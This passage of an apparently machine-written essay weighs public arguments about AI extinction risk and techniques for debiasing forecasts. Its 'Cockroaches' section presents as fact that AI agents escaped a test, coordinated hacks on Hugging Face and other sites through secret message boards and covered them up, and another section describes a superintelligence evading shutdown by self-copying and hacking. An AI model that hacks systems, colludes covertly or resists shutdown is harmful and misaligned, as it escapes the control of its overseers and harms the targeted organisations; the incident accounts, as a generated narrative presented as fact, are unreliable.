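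A reader who keeps track of outcomes and dates will notice that the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the most likely year for something earlier. Even the most likely year can be unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, she is 80% sure that the event won't happen in 2027. If 2027 passes without the event, that would therefore count against fast timelines, but hardly at all against a one-in-five estimate with no date attached.

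Alexander and Pinker may also disagree less than their letters suggest. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

### Cockroaches

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) compares AI incidents to cockroaches, arguing that if you see one, you probably have an infestation. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on secret message boards and tried to cover it up. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI also confirmed attacks on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a site where programmers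 share code, although it called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". Security researchers say agents hit more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

The word "deniers" in the headline is a remark about opponents, and the argument is just as strong without it. The remaining argument is that known incidents suggest there are unknown ones. How many depends on the share of attacks that outsiders learn about, which nobody knows. The confirmed attacks had eight targets, so we should expect about 16 targets in total if outsiders learn of half of all such attacks, and about 80 if they learn of one in ten.

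OpenAI's silence about the other sites is only weak evidence against the company. Suppose a company would stay silent 90% of the time if an accusation were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because it would sometimes deny a false one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the accusation is true from 50% to 60%. The researchers' records and OpenAI's confirmation of what outsiders had reported about RubyGems are much stronger evidence.

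Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, as saying that future swarms of agents might hide their tracks and companies might cover up problems, so another clear warning may not come in time. She is right that a quiet year would then be weak reassurance. But if another attack should raise your estimate of the danger, a year without one should lower it at least slightly, rather than raise it.

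Eighty hacked companies would be a serious security problem, but it would take further steps to get from there to extinction. Cotra addresses this gap when she says that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She studied the incident closely, but this is a judgment, and a critic could dispute it without disputing any of the hacks. In the subtitle, Futrelle tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The hacks are a good reason for rules on testing and disclosure, even if the argument that they point to extinction fails.

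### Everyone dies, or no one does

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) is a *Reason* magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Chilson, they claim that research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and that these will inevitably kill everyone. He objects that they support this claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments", unexamined premises and a definition of intelligence that already contains their conclusion.

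These criticisms address the argument, so there is little to cross out. If they all succeed, the book has failed to show that catastrophe is inevitable, but the chance of catastrophe could still be 90% or 0.1%. Chilson's title is a definite forecast, which these objections can't support. Editors often write titles, so Chilson may not be the one who inferred that the conclusion is false because the argument is bad.

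The complaint about the definition of intelligence is the easiest one for a reader to check. She can look up the authors' definition and see whether it covers only solving problems or also assumes that the machine has goals and will defeat anyone who gets in its way.

### "Don't build one"

Besides the Distraction Argument, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two other popular arguments against focusing on existential risk. The first premise of the Argument from Human Frailty is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design, malicious use or shortsighted regulation. The second is that we have other good reasons to reduce those failings. The conclusion is that we needn't spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligence.

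Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent many serious risks, but they don't think the conclusion follows. People may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. And if every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing, the premise is true but uninformative. The conclusion is also about how to spend money, so even a sound version of the argument wouldn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

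The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker gave the simplest version in a book: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Others point out that AI will depend on people for electricity and chips until machines run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt said people could turn the AI off. He seems to have changed his mind since, and in 2023 he warned of an existential risk from malicious use of AI.

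Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could make money, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They think not building one is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in advance and then cooperate. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, and no leading AI company joined.

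The paper's reply to the later checkpoints depends on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. Such a system might well defeat a shutdown, but the definition doesn't show that anyone will build one, or that people couldn't stop the weaker systems that came first. Chilson makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to check the paper carefully, which readers can do because every premise is numbered.

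Even if the Checkpoints argument is sound, it shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe. We can't infer from this how likely they are to do so, just as we can't infer how many smokers will quit from the fact that most of them could.

### Who is behind the warnings?

Many arguments about AI risk are about the people giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is skeptical of the warnings but accepts that the AI company employees who give them are sincere. He adds that we needn't believe the warnings just because the employees do, and that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist community. His first point is right, and his second is a good reason not to count a hundred members of one community as a hundred independent opinions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

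In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers people more cynical than Karpf. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. For the second point, he cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey. In the results, now published, of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

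That is strong evidence against the idea that the warnings are only marketing, and it weakens Karpf's suggestion that they come from one community. It doesn't show that the researchers are right, and it doesn't clearly show that they have become more worried since 2023, when the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Even if Alexander's argument succeeds completely, it only removes a bad reason to ignore the warnings, and a reader still has to decide whether the danger is real.

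People can examine the motives of the other side in the same way. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups are promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI. He also grants that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings and deserve skepticism too. An industry that fights hard doesn't necessarily have something to hide, because companies also fight rules that would merely cost them money. AI companies would probably resist whether or not AI could kill everyone.

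### Earlier prophets of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong each time. In a video responding to Alexander, the podcasters Malcolm and Simone Collins compare fears about AI with these failed predictions and with past moral panics.

Part of this argument is sound. If more than 200 predictions of the end of the world have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows only that a stranger on a street corner has made another such prediction. A long record of false alarms is also a good reason to give the next alarm less weight.

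The record of failed doomsday predictions doesn't refute warnings about AI. Most of those predictions were religious, and nobody would have been left to record a correct one. Even a warning that deserves no weight should leave your estimate of the risk unchanged, not lower it.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives a better comparison in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In 1945, physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. The worry was reasonable, since nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. Someone who relied on the record of failed prophecies would have correctly answered no, but the physicists were still right to do the calculation. They could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so both the historical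 record and caution deserve more weight for AI than they did for the bomb.

Cegłowski subtitled his talk "The Idea That Eats Smart People", a remark about psychology, but he also set out the premises of Bostrom's argument so that listeners could examine them. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, published a reply in 2017 that answered the arguments about whether the core idea is right separately from the complaint that worrying about AI looks bad to outsiders.

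### Arguing against your first answer

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They could test as many other sets of three as they liked. Only 21% correctly said that the numbers just had to go up. Someone who guesses "increase by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, and will never find the mistake without trying a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 50.

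*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews this experiment and many possible remedies for bias. One of the better-supported remedies is considering the opposite. In a study of anchoring, people were less influenced by the first number they saw if they listed several reasons why it had nothing to do with the answer. Explaining how events could have turned out differently also reduces hindsight bias.

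A reader who puts the risk from AI at 1% could write down why it might be 20%, and a reader at 50% could write down why it might be 2%. The reasons should be specific enough to check. Trying hard to do this sometimes makes people more certain of their original view, so readers could also ask someone who disagrees for reasons.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wonders whether he worries less than Yudkowsky because he is an academic conformist, afraid of sounding strange. He answers that he has publicly said things far more likely to get him into trouble. Checking his past behavior is a better test than asking himself whether he feels biased, though someone who is brave on one subject can still be cautious on another.

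### Words your opponent would accept

Before answering an argument, a reader can try to summarize it in a way its author would accept. Pinker and Alexander both struggle to do this. Pinker describes the worried side as imagining "perfect omniscience", but Alexander says his argument needs only models that keep getting more intelligent until they pass humans. Alexander says Pinker seems to have thought further progress implausible at each stage, but the 2023 remark he quotes from Pinker, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", doesn't rule out slower improvement.

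Alexander copied out Pinker's argument before replying, which lets readers compare it with his reply. The best evidence on what this check achieves comes from the 2023 collaboration, whose participants learned to list each other's arguments accurately but hardly changed their estimates. Restating a view fairly stops people from refuting something nobody believes, but it doesn't seem to bring them to agreement.

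### The same standard for both sides

People can apply different standards without noticing. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. A fair reader would decide how much a blunder counts before finding out which side it helps.

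Readers should also judge both sides' forecasts by the same standard. Anyone who holds Pinker's record against him should also count Yudkowsky's early dates for AI and *AI 2027*, which predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Failed prophecies of doom should be weighed alongside Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the age of the Earth and Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction. A simple way to check for a double standard is to imagine the same argument with the opposite conclusion. For example, a reader who wouldn't distrust a group of skeptics for belonging to one social circle shouldn't distrust a group of worried researchers for that reason.

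In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more exact check for preferences, called the reversal test. If someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is about the best one. If she can't, she may prefer it because of status quo bias.

Suppose a minister opposes both speeding up AI research and slowing it down. The present pace results from chip prices, investors' moods and competition between companies, and nobody chose it because it was best for humanity. The test only requires her to give a reason for keeping that pace, and she may have a good one, such as that any change would disrupt businesses that have planned around it.

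The test doesn't work for forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 5% thinks 1% and 20% are both worse estimates, but that isn't a sign of bias, because an estimate is supposed to be better than the numbers on either side of it.

### Writing it down first

After something happens, we easily believe that we expected it. Roy-Stang and Davies report that people showed much less of this bias in the laboratory when they could see a list of their earlier reasoning. They recommend that organizations record the reasons for their forecasts and review them later. Pinker and Alexander both like bets for a similar reason, though Pinker says people should bet on predictions that someone can verify rather than on which debater an audience prefers.

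Naming in advance what would change your mind also reveals inconsistent estimates. Suppose a civil servant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She writes that she would go up to 20% if an AI system escaped from a test next year and resisted shutdown, and down to 8% if none did. These figures fit together only if she thinks such an escape has about a 17% chance, because

$$0.17 \times 20\% + 0.83 \times 8\% \approx 10\%$$

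If she thinks the chance of an escape is 50%, the average of her two future estimates is 14%. She should raise her estimate to 14% now or change one of the other figures.

### Averaging forecasts

A reader who can't decide whom to believe can combine several people's estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones, although it was no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue. Those were short-term questions, so nobody knows how well combining estimates works for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

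The method of averaging matters when estimates are far apart. Suppose five people estimate the risk at 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17% because the highest estimate pulls it up, while the median is 5%. Another method is to multiply the five people's odds together and take the fifth root, which also gives about 5% here.

Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. If the person who said 60% persuades two friends to join and repeat his figure, the median rises from 5% to 20% without any new evidence. People should therefore write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The choice of people matters just as much, since averaging only the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration would have given a figure more than a hundred times lower than averaging only the concerned participants.

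### What training can do

Roy-Stang and Davies collected results for several remedies, and simply warning people about a bias often isn't enough.

| Bias | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Small payment for the right answer | Errors fell from 58% to 33% |
| Conjunction fallacy | Consulting one other person, or two | Errors fell to 34%, or 17% |
| Anchoring | Knowing about the bias | Not effective |
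| Anchoring | Listing reasons why the number is irrelevant | Less bias |
| Judging probability by resemblance | A definition and an example | Less bias among operations managers |
| Overconfidence | Explanation and feedback on past errors | Less bias, but still far too confident |
| Following the crowd | A warning in financial software | No reduction |
| Framing | None found | |

Talking to two other people reduced the conjunction fallacy more than payment did, at least when the question had a provably correct answer that one person could explain to the others. Questions about AI risk seldom have such an answer. The evidence on payment is mixed. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a study in which it reduced anchoring in forecasts, but Yudkowsky reported that it made no difference in earlier experiments.

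None of these results shows that training improves estimates of extinction risk, and Roy-Stang and Davies call for tests inside AI companies, safety organizations and government agencies. They give no figures for how long the benefits of training last, so someone who took a course on bias last year would do better to keep using a written checklist than to assume the course permanently removed her biases.
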